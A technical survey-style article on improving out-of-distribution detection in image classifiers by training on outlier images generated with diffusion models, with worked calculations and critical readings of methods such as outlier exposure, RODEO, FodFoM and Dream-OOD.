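# Generating outlier training images with diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection

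## Why classifiers are trained on images of unfamiliar things

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned in training. An image classifier should flag an OOD image instead of naming a class. Images that belong to the learned classes, and to the same kind of data, are in-distribution (ID). One established way to teach a classifier to detect OOD images is to include pictures of things outside its classes in its training. Collecting these pictures by hand is laborious, and since 2023 researchers have made them with text-to-image diffusion models, which generate a picture from a written description.

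Ordinary training doesn't constrain what a classifier outputs for images that belong to none of its classes. A classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The probabilities always add up to one, and there is no entry for "none of these", so a classifier with no moose class must still divide the whole probability for a picture of a moose among the classes it has. It could in principle spread the probability evenly, but ordinary training only rewards a high probability on the right class for known images. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed an object detector trained on driving scenes labelling a moose as a known object with high confidence, and Du (2025) gave a similar example with a helicopter in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine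 Learning*.

There is also a geometric reason. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays within one piece, where each logit changes linearly at its own rate. The fastest-growing logit's lead over the others then increases without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights. The paper also notes that the theorem is limited because pixel values are bounded, so a valid image cannot be scaled up forever.

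In their measurements on real images, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks, had an average top probability of 0.949 on test images of those classes. The average was 0.800 on SVHN, which consists of street-view house numbers, and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes do not overlap with the ten. Unfamiliar images got somewhat lower confidence, but a user who saw only the output "truck, 80%" would have little reason to doubt it.

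### Scoring an image and judging the detector

An OOD detector gives each image a score for how familiar it is and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier abstains and, for example, a doctor or a redundant sensor takes over. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. Engineers set the threshold using only ID images, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

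The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead, which for logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

A low energy indicates that an image is familiar to the classifier. The energy is the negative natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For a three-class classifier with the peaked logits (10, 2, 1), the exponentials are about 22,026, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to about 22,037 and give an energy of about −10.0. The flat logits (3, 3, 3) give a sum of about 60.3 and a higher energy of about −4.1.

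Softmax would also separate those two cases, since it gives 0.9995 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Softmax and energy differ on logits such as (5, −3, −4). The differences between these logits are the same as in the first case, so the top softmax probability is again 0.9995, but the energy is only −5.0. Energy reflects the overall height of the logits, which softmax ignores, and that height is informative because training lowers the energy of the images it uses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

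Most papers report two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. If 40 of 100 OOD images pass at that threshold, FPR95 is 40%. AUROC uses no threshold. It compares every ID image with every OOD image and gives the share of pairs in which the ID image scores as more familiar. A score that carried no information would give an AUROC of 50%.

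FPR95 and AUROC are only loosely related. In the example, the 95 accepted ID images all outscore the 60 rejected OOD images, so the detector ranks 5,700 pairs correctly. The 40 accepted OOD images all outscore the 5 rejected ID images, so it ranks 200 pairs incorrectly. The other 4,100 pairs could be ranked either way, so an FPR95 of 40% is compatible with any AUROC from 57% to 98%. In practice, when Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, without retraining it, the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

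Both scores are post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained classifier and involve no outliers. How well they do depends heavily on the OOD images in the test. Near-OOD images closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images plainly do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has "automobile" and "truck" classes, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and a house number is far-OOD. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) reports that OpenOOD, a shared benchmark, sorts its test sets this way by their similarity to the ID data. The division is less principled for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that these classes are so varied that the benchmark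 instead divides the test sets by how hard each one is for detectors.

### Outlier exposure

If training leaves the classifier unconstrained on unfamiliar images, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a large auxiliary collection of outlier images, which serve as examples of the unfamiliar. They continued training an already trained classifier on a mixture of its own data and the outliers, with a loss that favours near-equal class probabilities on the outliers. The training outliers were disjoint from the OOD test images, so any improvement had to come from generalisation.

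It did generalise. For CIFAR-100, they used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. The share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. (They also call this FPR95, but it swaps the roles of ID and OOD images, so it can't be compared with the FPR95 defined above.) A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers also detected emojis. With an energy-based loss and the same source of outliers, Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 classifier from 33.0% to 3.3%.

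The choice of outliers matters a great deal, and those that are easy to make have given limited results. Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise, but the classifier soon learned the noise pattern itself and detected new OOD images no better than before. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with blurred noise and training images with scrambled pixels. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC against house numbers rose from 85.0% to 97.8%, but AUROC against CIFAR-100 did not improve (85.6% before, 85.0% after). The noise taught the classifier to reject only things that look nothing like its classes. For near-OOD images, the outliers probably have to look like real pictures and resemble the known classes without belonging to them.

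Real photographs of unfamiliar things are hard to collect. They have to be diverse, and someone has to check that none of them show the known classes. If trucks are a known class, an unnoticed truck among the outliers trains the classifier to be less confident about trucks. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and for larger pictures they removed the thousand standard ImageNet classes from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. This was feasible because they worked with well-documented public datasets. Du, Wang and colleagues argued that a sufficiently diverse collection may be out of reach for many applications, and that cleaning is a burden even when such a collection is available.

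Their own method, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), generates feature vectors, the numbers in the classifier's layer just before the logits, instead of images. It models each known class as a Gaussian distribution over these vectors, with one mean per class and a covariance that all classes share. It draws vectors from these Gaussians, keeps the ones with very low likelihood, and passes them through the last layer as if they had come from OOD images. NPOS, from *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), drops the Gaussian assumption. It selects training points with a large k-NN distance, the distance to the k-th nearest training point, adds random noise to them, and keeps the candidates that land farthest from the data. *OVOR* (2024), which reuses this procedure for classifiers that learn new classes in stages, notes that it can still return points lying among the training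 samples. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for generating images instead. The first is that nobody can look at a feature vector and see whether it represents something familiar, such as an ordinary hen. The second is that full images have variety and fine detail that feature vectors lack. The first reason holds by construction, but the second is a conjecture that only detection results can support.

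### How a text-to-image diffusion model draws

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in T steps, so that after step t the image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image is left. A neural network receives $x_t$ and the step number and learns to predict the noise. The predicted noise can then be used to solve the equation for the original image. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.05. If the network correctly predicts −0.4, solving the equation gives 0.8.

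To generate a new image, the model runs the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in its input, and uses that prediction to estimate the clean image. It then mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats these steps on the result. The first estimates are vague, and detail appears as the noise level drops.

Stable Diffusion, the model that Du, Sun and colleagues used, is a latent diffusion model. An encoder compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The model adds and removes noise on that grid, which takes much less computation than working on pixels, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

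A diffusion model takes in text through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a hen" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents it as a sequence of vectors. The vector for the class name is its token embedding. The denoising network takes these vectors as an extra input at every step, and they guide what it draws. The space of these vectors is called the conditioning space. A vector in this space does not have to correspond to a word, so the model will still draw something if one replaces the token embedding of "hen" with a nearby vector.

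Guidance sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the condition c and one with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler combines them, in the form that Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, give, as

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+\beta)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \beta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t).$$

With β = 0, the sampler uses only the conditional prediction. With β = 2, a conditional prediction of 0.5 and an unconditional one of 0.3 combine to 0.9, so the sampler goes past the conditional prediction in the direction the text shifts it.

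Stable Diffusion is attractive for generating outliers because its developers trained it on 5 billion image–caption pairs from the web, which cover far more than any 100-class dataset. Du, Sun and colleagues used it without further training. They describe their method as needing only the in-distribution data and the class names. Users don't have to collect anything else, but the generator's own training data is in effect a very large auxiliary dataset.

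### The usual training and test sets

Most work on generated outliers takes its known classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 of ImageNet's thousand classes, with photographs at ordinary resolution. The table lists the OOD test sets that Du, Sun and colleagues paired with each dataset, next to the OpenOOD sets. In the second row, the OpenOOD columns refer to OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark.

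| Known classes | Du, Sun and colleagues | OpenOOD near-OOD | OpenOOD far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, Textures | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Places365, Places, SUN, LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Textures contains surface patterns. The iNaturalist subset contains 110 classes of plants. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced set of 200 ImageNet classes. SSB-Hard takes classes that resemble the known ones from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO contains difficult images picked by hand. Most of the sets in the second column are far-OOD. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes this as a limitation for CIFAR classifiers in particular, on the grounds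 that near-OOD classes are more relevant to safety-critical systems.

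## Prompting for outliers with class names and descriptions

The simplest way to make an outlier image is to prompt a diffusion model with the name of something outside the known classes. If a classifier is trained on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the other 900 names can be used. One puts each name into a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a cheetah", generates about a hundred images, and adds them to the training data as outliers.

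In *Dream the Impossible*, Du and colleagues compared this with their own method, Dream-OOD, which replaces the class name in the prompt with a vector sampled near the edge of a known class. They used the 900 class names left out of ImageNet-100 and generated 100,000 images, as many as for Dream-OOD. That is about 111 per name if they spread them evenly. The first row below, from the same paper, gives the energy score of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

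| Training outliers | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 89.46 | 77.07 | 80.19 |
| Pictures of the leftover class names | 87.84 | 85.87 | 49.89 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.02 | 90.15 | 40.31 |

Of the five ways of conditioning the generator that the paper compares, class names gave the lowest AUROC on both datasets. They still helped a good deal on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, the classifier scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained without outliers, so the 100,000 generated images apparently made detection worse.

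### Why the leftover names did badly

Du and colleagues don't explain this particular result, but they argue that words are in general a poor way to specify outliers. There are too many possible outliers to list, and the most useful ones lie just outside a known class, where there may be no word for what the image shows. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) similarly argue in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the best conditioning inputs for the generator lie where its output changes from known to unfamiliar images. There is no particular reason to expect a class name to fall there.

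*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem for Gaussian data on how the distance between training outliers and known images affects detection. A one-dimensional case illustrates it. Suppose a detector reduces each image to one number. Known images fall around 0 and the unfamiliar images in the test set fall around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers also fall around 3, the best boundary is at 1.5, and the detector misclassifies 6.7% of each kind. If the training outliers fall around 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the detector accepts half of the unfamiliar images as known.

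FPR95 would not reveal this failure, because it resets the threshold using ID images and both detectors rank the images identically. A second theorem in the paper describes a failure that changing the threshold cannot fix. If all the training outliers lie in one direction from the known data, the detector learns to recognize outliers only in that direction, and it scores unfamiliar images on the opposite side as more familiar than the known ones. Training outliers therefore have to be varied as well as close to the known data.

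Distance alone probably doesn't explain the result on ImageNet-100, though. Du and colleagues' 100 known classes include leopard, lion and tiger, and the leftover names include jaguar, cheetah and snow leopard, which are very similar to leopards. These three would account for only about 333 of the 100,000 pictures, but many other known classes also have close relatives on the list.

Some leftover names may be too close to known classes. For example, "tabby" is a known class and "tiger cat" is a leftover name, but both can produce a striped house cat. The classifier would then train on nearly the same picture as both a known class and an outlier.

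Another possible reason is the choice of test sets. The OOD sets for ImageNet-100 contain plants, scenes and surface textures, while most ImageNet names refer to animals and manufactured objects. A classifier that has learned to reject cheetahs may not have learned to reject a cracked wall. If so, the result is weak evidence about near-OOD images, where neighbouring class names should help most.

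The generated pictures may also differ from the training photographs in more than their class. Du and colleagues noticed that prompting with the names of known classes produced pictures of a single centred object, unlike ImageNet's photographs. If the same holds for the leftover names, the classifier can separate outliers partly by composition, and so learns less about class.

The CIFAR-100 result raises a more basic doubt, because Du and colleagues describe the names only as the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100. If they reused that list unchanged, it included porcupine, skunk, cockroach, orange and pickup truck, which are all CIFAR-100 classes. At 111 pictures per name, they would have trained the classifier on 111 porcupine pictures as outliers and 500 as in-distribution images. They may well have removed such names, but the 49.89% would be easier to interpret if the paper listed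 the names they used.

### Choosing nearer words

RODEO picks its words by their closeness to the known class. Mirzaei and colleagues start with Word2Vec, an older language model that represents each word as a vector based on the words that tend to occur around it. They take the 1,000 nearest neighbours of the class name, so that "screw" leads to "nail". They then remove words that mean nearly the same as the class name, using distances between CLIP text embeddings and the threshold

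$$\tau_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert E_T(y_i) - E_T(y_j) \rVert .$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the ImageNet class names and $E_T$ is CLIP's text encoder, so the threshold is the average distance between two ImageNet names. The method discards any candidate closer than that to a known class name. It then samples from the remaining words, favoring those more similar to the class name.

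Taken literally, this filter is strict. Most pairs of ImageNet names are unrelated ("leopard" and "toaster", for example), so a candidate has to be about as far from the class name as an unrelated word. "Cheetah" would probably fail the test for "leopard". The filter helps keep known classes out of the outliers, but it seems to do so by discarding many of the near misses that the method is meant to find.

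RODEO also uses 14 fixed phrases that describe damage, such as "A photo of a broken X" and "A photo of X with a scratch", and adds the label "others" for variety. The damage phrases suit product inspection, where the detector should catch a cracked screw, but they make less sense for a classifier, since a scratched truck is still a truck. *Dream-Box* (2025) has a similar aim for object detectors, which both locate and name the objects in an image. It inserts the class name into generic Stable Diffusion prompts to get objects that resemble the known ones but have distinguishing features.

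Mirzaei and colleagues add noise to a real training image and then steer it towards the chosen word. Their comparisons include images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts alone. In the table, each detector is trained on a single class and has to flag the others, and the values are AUROC averaged over classes. Head-CT is a dataset of brain scans.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Head-CT |
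|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, prompts alone | 62.4 | 54.8 | 84.3 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 | 79.6 | 90.0 | 61.8 |
| RODEO | 87.4 | 79.6 | 99.4 | 87.3 |

Prompts alone did much worse than RODEO everywhere, and on CIFAR-100 they were not far above chance. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this to the prompted images looking very different from the known ones. RODEO also uses a different generator, however, so the gap isn't due to the starting image alone. The detectors also underwent adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool them. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the scores can't be compared with Dream-OOD's.

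The second row is relevant to deciding whether to generate outliers at all. For CIFAR, ordinary ImageNet photographs worked as well as RODEO's pictures. Generated outliers were worth generating for handwritten digits and brain scans, which look nothing like web photographs. The damage phrases had no obvious benefit on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographed products with defects, where one would most expect them to help. RODEO reached 61.5 there, and ImageNet photographs reached 64.6.

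### Captions instead of names

A class name doesn't specify pose, surroundings or lighting, all of which vary within a class. *FodFoM* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a four-step procedure that includes writing a full description of every training image and slightly altering the description's embedding.

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the training image. It tends to be vague about the class (it writes "bird" for a brambling), so the method puts "This is a photo of brambling and" in front of the caption.
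2. CLIP's text encoder turns the whole description into an embedding $t$. The mean over all images of the class is $\mu$.
3. The method keeps the descriptions least similar to the mean, 20% of them for ImageNet-100 and 30% for CIFAR-100, and moves each one a little further out:
$$t^{o} = t + \gamma \, \frac{t - \mu}{\lVert t - \mu \rVert}.$$
4. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from each $t^{o}$. Three values of γ for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100 give several pictures per description.

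For ImageNet-100, this came to 78,000 images. The method needs no training of its own before generation, and it can handle multi-word class names, which Chen and colleagues say Dream-OOD can't.

The step in the formula is very small, with a largest γ of 0.00009 for ImageNet-100. If the embeddings have length 1, as CLIP embeddings often do, this step turns the vector by at most 0.005 degrees, and it turns longer embeddings even less. Stable Diffusion would probably still draw the described class after so slight a change. Chen and colleagues show sample pictures that they describe as related to the known classes but outside them. However, any drift could come from the unusual captions or the generator's errors. The paper doesn't test pictures made from the unaltered captions, which would show whether the step causes the drift.

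FodFoM makes a second kind of outlier without a diffusion model. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, locates the known object in a training photograph, and the method blurs the box around it, hiding the object but keeping the background. The method skips photographs in which the object fills half the image or more. Other researchers had found that classifiers often accept unfamiliar images whose backgrounds resemble those in the training images, and these outliers target that mistake.

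Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each part separately. Their baseline is ReAct, a post-hoc detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy. They also added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes the others apart. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100.

| Added to the baseline | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
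|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.06 | 44.06 |
| Contrastive loss | 58.08 | 40.54 |
| Blurred-object images | 53.32 | 35.49 |
| Generated images | 40.85 | 36.32 |
| Both kinds of image | 35.31 | 35.00 |
| Blurred-object images and loss | 51.22 | 34.79 |
| Everything | 33.17 | 33.44 |

On CIFAR-100, the generated images account for most of the improvement. On ImageNet-100, adding them to the blurred photographs lowers FPR95 by only 0.5 points without the contrastive loss and 1.4 points with it. Someone with large photographs and a limited budget could start with blurring and lose little detection performance.

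The CIFAR-100 result also depends on the network. With the deeper ResNet-34, the full method's FPR95 rose to 44.62%, mainly because its error on cropped LSUN scenes increased from 26.79% to 71.38%. The choice of captioning model mattered less. Replacing the captioner with GIT changed FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 33.44% to 34.36% for a ResNet-50 and from 34.18% to 31.92% for a ResNet-101.

### Lookalikes from a language model

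Word2Vec measures whether words appear in similar sentences, not whether the things they name look alike. *SimLabel* (2025) asks a large language model directly for classes that look similar to a given class. Its examples for "cat" are lion, owl and manul, a small wild cat.

*SimLabel*, however, uses these names in the opposite way to outlier exposure. It scores images with CLIP and counts resemblance to "lion" or "manul" as evidence that an image shows a cat, on the grounds that real cats resemble these classes more than do unfamiliar images that CLIP mistakes for cats. Outlier exposure with the same list would teach a classifier that a manul is not a cat. Both can be reasonable, because whether a lookalike should count as an outlier depends on how the user wants the classifier to treat it.

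*Vision Also You Need* (2026) takes more care to keep the names outside the known class. It gives a multimodal model, one that accepts images as well as text, a category such as "husky dog" and prompts it for visually similar categories outside the same primary group. This should rule out other dogs, including any that a viewer would also call a husky. But it also rules out the wolfhounds and malamutes that a husky classifier is most likely to misclassify.

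Either list could be used directly as prompts for Stable Diffusion. The natural test would be to repeat Du and colleagues' comparison with the new names instead of the 900 leftover names, and to include near-OOD test sets. Better names would not remove the generator's mistakes, which are easiest to see for a single class.

### From "leopard" to a picture

If the class is leopard and the known classes are Du and colleagues' 100 ImageNet classes, a list of similar animals would probably contain jaguar, cheetah, snow leopard, panther, lion and tiger. Lion and tiger have to be removed because they are known classes, and "panther" because a black panther may be a leopard with a dark coat. The table shows what might go wrong with the remaining names and with the other kinds of prompt.

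| Wording | What it should produce | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a jaguar" | A similar cat of another species | The model draws a car, or a cat whose markings could be a leopard's |
| "a photo of a snow leopard" | A pale, thick-furred cat | The word "leopard" dominates, and the result is a leopard in snow |
| "a photo of a cheetah" | A slim cat with solid spots | Probably the safest of the three, though the model may mix up the coats |
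| "a photo of a leopard with a scratch" | A damaged specimen | It is still a leopard |
| A caption of a leopard in a tree, slightly altered | Something close to the scene but outside the class | It is very likely still a leopard |
| A leopard photograph with the animal blurred | Branches or grassland | A second leopard outside the box stays visible |

The prompt "jaguar", meant to produce an outlier for a classifier that knows leopards, may instead produce a car or a leopard. The car is still an outlier, but it is too far from the known classes to help training much. The leopard does more harm because, labeled as an outlier, it trains the classifier to doubt real leopards. Names close to the known classes are therefore potentially the most useful and also the riskiest. RODEO uses CLIP to filter out generated images of known classes, but such a filter must also be able to tell a jaguar from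 a leopard.

Image size makes this worse. CIFAR-100 also has a leopard class, and every outlier for a CIFAR-100 classifier shrinks to 32 by 32 pixels. This removes the pattern inside a jaguar's spots, so even an accurate image of a jaguar is in effect a leopard mislabeled as an outlier. Cheetahs might still be distinguishable by their build, but I expect many of the images to be ambiguous.

The list of names is also specific to one set of known classes. Papers that use "ImageNet-100" don't all use the same hundred classes. The version in Chen and colleagues' main experiments includes snow leopard but not leopard, so "leopard" is a valid outlier name there but "snow leopard" is not.

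### Outliers that stay as text

If the outlier names are good, generating images of them may be unnecessary. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a detector built on it can compare a photograph directly with the phrase "a photo of a jaguar". Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "leopard" and 0.29 to "jaguar". CLIP-type classifiers usually divide such similarities by a small number, here 0.01, before applying softmax, which gives "jaguar" a probability of 0.88 and "leopard" 0.12. If "jaguar" is on the list of outlier names, the detector flags the image. Without it, "leopard" would get all the probability.

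*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) collects a large set of outlier class names, encodes them with CLIP's text encoder, and condenses them into a small set of prototypes, because the full list contains too much irrelevant material. It also generates some deliberately hard prototypes. A test image's similarity to the prototypes then helps to separate ID from OOD images. Because the method generates no images, it avoids the car, the leopard in snow and any visual trace of the generator. It still has the weakness that Du and colleagues pointed out, since the list doesn't help detect an unfamiliar object that resembles nothing named on it.

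Detectors based on CLIP can be very strong. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Mirzaei and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 93.7% for PLP, one such detector, and 88.1% for RODEO. When they altered the test images to fool the detectors, PLP fell to 0.0% and RODEO to 64.7%. RODEO's adversarial training explains much of both differences, so the comparison doesn't show whether text outliers are better or worse than image outliers.

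The choice mostly depends on the classifier. A network that takes only pixels, such as the ResNet-34 that Du and colleagues trained, has no text encoder, so the word "jaguar" can be used in its training only after it is converted to an image or a feature vector.

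## Sampling low-density embeddings and decoding them into images

Dream-OOD, which Du and colleagues compared with the leftover class names, generates images without using a word for what they show. For example, it replaces the token embedding of "hen" with a vector that is close to the embeddings of the training set's hen images but outside the region where most of them fall.

Finding such a vector requires knowing where hen pictures fall, and the token embedding gives only a single point per class. Dream-OOD therefore starts by training an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector, to place the training images around the tokens of their classes. Du and colleagues call the result a text-conditioned latent space. The method then generates each outlier in five steps:

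1. Choose a training image whose embedding has a large k-NN distance. This is the anchor.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the anchor's embedding several times, which gives a set of candidates.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest k-NN distance.
4. Rescale it to the length of the class's token embedding.
5. Put it in the prompt in place of the class token and run Stable Diffusion.

Dream-OOD takes its first three steps from NPOS but applies them in a space that Stable Diffusion can decode into images. Du and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 outlier images per class.

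### Training the encoder towards the tokens

The encoder $h$ produces a vector for an image $x$, and the method scales that vector to length 1, giving $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$. The token embeddings $T(y)$ stay fixed throughout, so only the image encoder learns. With C classes, the loss for an image of class y is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(T(y)^\top z / t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(T(y_j)^\top z / t)},$$

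where $t$ is a temperature that Du and colleagues set to 0.1. This is the ordinary classification loss, except that fixed token embeddings replace the weights that a classifier would normally learn for each class.

Suppose that all tokens have length 1, there are 100 classes, and an image embedding has a similarity of 0.5 to its own token and 0.1 to each of the other 99. Dividing by the temperature of 0.1 gives 5 and 1, so the probability of the right class is 148/(148 + 269), or 0.36. If the similarity to its own token rises to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.97. With a temperature of 1, a similarity of 0.9 would give a probability of only about 0.02, so the encoder needs the low temperature to reach a small loss.

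Du and colleagues interpret the loss through the von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for vectors of length 1. Its density for class c is

$$p(z) = Z_m(\kappa)\, \exp(\kappa\, \mu_c^\top z),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of the class, $\kappa$ is the concentration (a higher value means a tighter cluster), and $Z_m(\kappa)$ is a constant that depends only on $\kappa$ and the number of dimensions m. If all classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $z$ belongs to class c as $\exp(\kappa \mu_c^\top z)$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The constants cancel. With the tokens as centres and $\kappa = 1/t$, this is exactly the fraction in the loss, so a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to a concentration of 10. The correspondence also requires tokens of length 1. If their lengths differed, each class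 would have its own concentration and the constants would no longer cancel.

Training can make the class clusters much tighter than a concentration of 10 implies. The paper does not specify the embedding dimension m, but the token vectors of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version Du and colleagues used, have 768 components. In 768 dimensions, a von Mises-Fisher distribution with concentration 10 is almost uniform over the sphere. The average cosine between a sample and the centre is about 10/768, or 0.013, an angle of 89 degrees, so classes that followed this distribution would overlap almost entirely. The loss maximises the probability of the right class given the embedding, not the density of the embedding given the class, so the trained embeddings need not follow the distribution. Du and colleagues show compact clusters in a two-dimensional projection. The sampling steps never use the von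 Mises-Fisher density, so they do not depend on whether the embeddings follow it.

### Choosing an anchor

Dream-OOD measures the distance from each training image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the training embeddings, with k = 300. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 training images per class, so a typical hen image has several hundred other hen images close by, and its distance is small. The distance is larger for a hen in odd surroundings or seen from an unusual angle. Du and colleagues treat points with a large distance as the boundary of the known data.

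An anchor of this kind is rare, but it is still a hen unless the photograph was mislabelled, in which case it is already an outlier. The anchor therefore only sets a starting point in the low-density region, and the noise has to produce the outliers. Each candidate is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the anchor, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. Du and colleagues note that the shape of this noise distribution matters little, but its width matters a great deal.

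### How far the noise moves an embedding

The noise adds an independent random number to each of the 768 components. If each number has standard deviation s, the squared length of the noise vector is close to 768s², so its length is close to 27.7s. In so many dimensions, a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The anchor has length 1, so the anchor, the noise and the candidate form approximately a right triangle, and the angle between the anchor and the candidate is about the arctangent of the noise length.

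Only the candidate's angle matters, because the next step fixes its length. Du and colleagues describe multiplying the candidate by the length of the original token embedding. The result matches the original length only if the candidate already has length 1, so the implementation presumably normalises it first.

The paper's best noise setting on ImageNet-100 is 0.03, given as the variance. The standard deviation would then be 0.173 and the noise would have length 4.8, nearly five times that of the anchor. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation, the noise has length 0.83. The table gives both readings for several of the settings tested.

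| Setting | Noise length, if variance | Angle from anchor | Noise length, if standard deviation | Angle from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.77 | 70° | 0.28 | 15° |
| 0.02 | 3.92 | 76° | 0.55 | 29° |
| 0.03 | 4.80 | 78° | 0.83 | 40° |
| 0.06 | 6.79 | 82° | 1.66 | 59° |
| 0.2 | 12.39 | 85° | 5.54 | 80° |

At 78 degrees, noise accounts for about 96% of the candidate's squared length, so very little of the hen remains. At 40 degrees, the anchor still accounts for most of the squared length.

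Du and colleagues varied the setting from 0.02 to 0.2 on ImageNet-100 and plotted the AUROC. Mild values worked best, and at 0.2 the images were far-OOD and didn't help the classifier learn a tight boundary. Their sample images for jellyfish, ladybug, beaver, apron and strawberry move gradually away from the class as the setting increases. This gradual change fits the standard-deviation reading better than the variance reading. Under the variance reading, every image would start from a vector that has little to do with the anchor, and going from 0.02 to 0.06 would turn the vector by only six more degrees.

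Dream-ID, an extension of the method, gives a stronger reason to doubt the variance reading. It generates additional pictures of the known classes instead of outliers. It picks anchors with a small k-NN distance, adds less noise, and gives each picture its anchor's label. An ImageNet-100 classifier trained on real pictures alone had an accuracy of 87.28%. When Du and colleagues added the generated pictures to the training set, accuracy was 87.62% at a setting of 0.005, 88.46% at 0.01, 87.72% at 0.02 and 87.28% at 0.03.

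At 0.01, the pictures resembled hens and beavers well enough to improve the classifier more than pictures from the plain prompt did (87.74%). This is much easier to explain if the vectors lay 15 degrees from their anchors than if they lay 70 degrees away. At 0.03, the value Dream-OOD uses for outliers, the pictures no longer improved ordinary accuracy. The classifier still did better than without generated pictures (10.91% against 8.69%) on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, so some of the pictures at 0.03 probably still showed their class.

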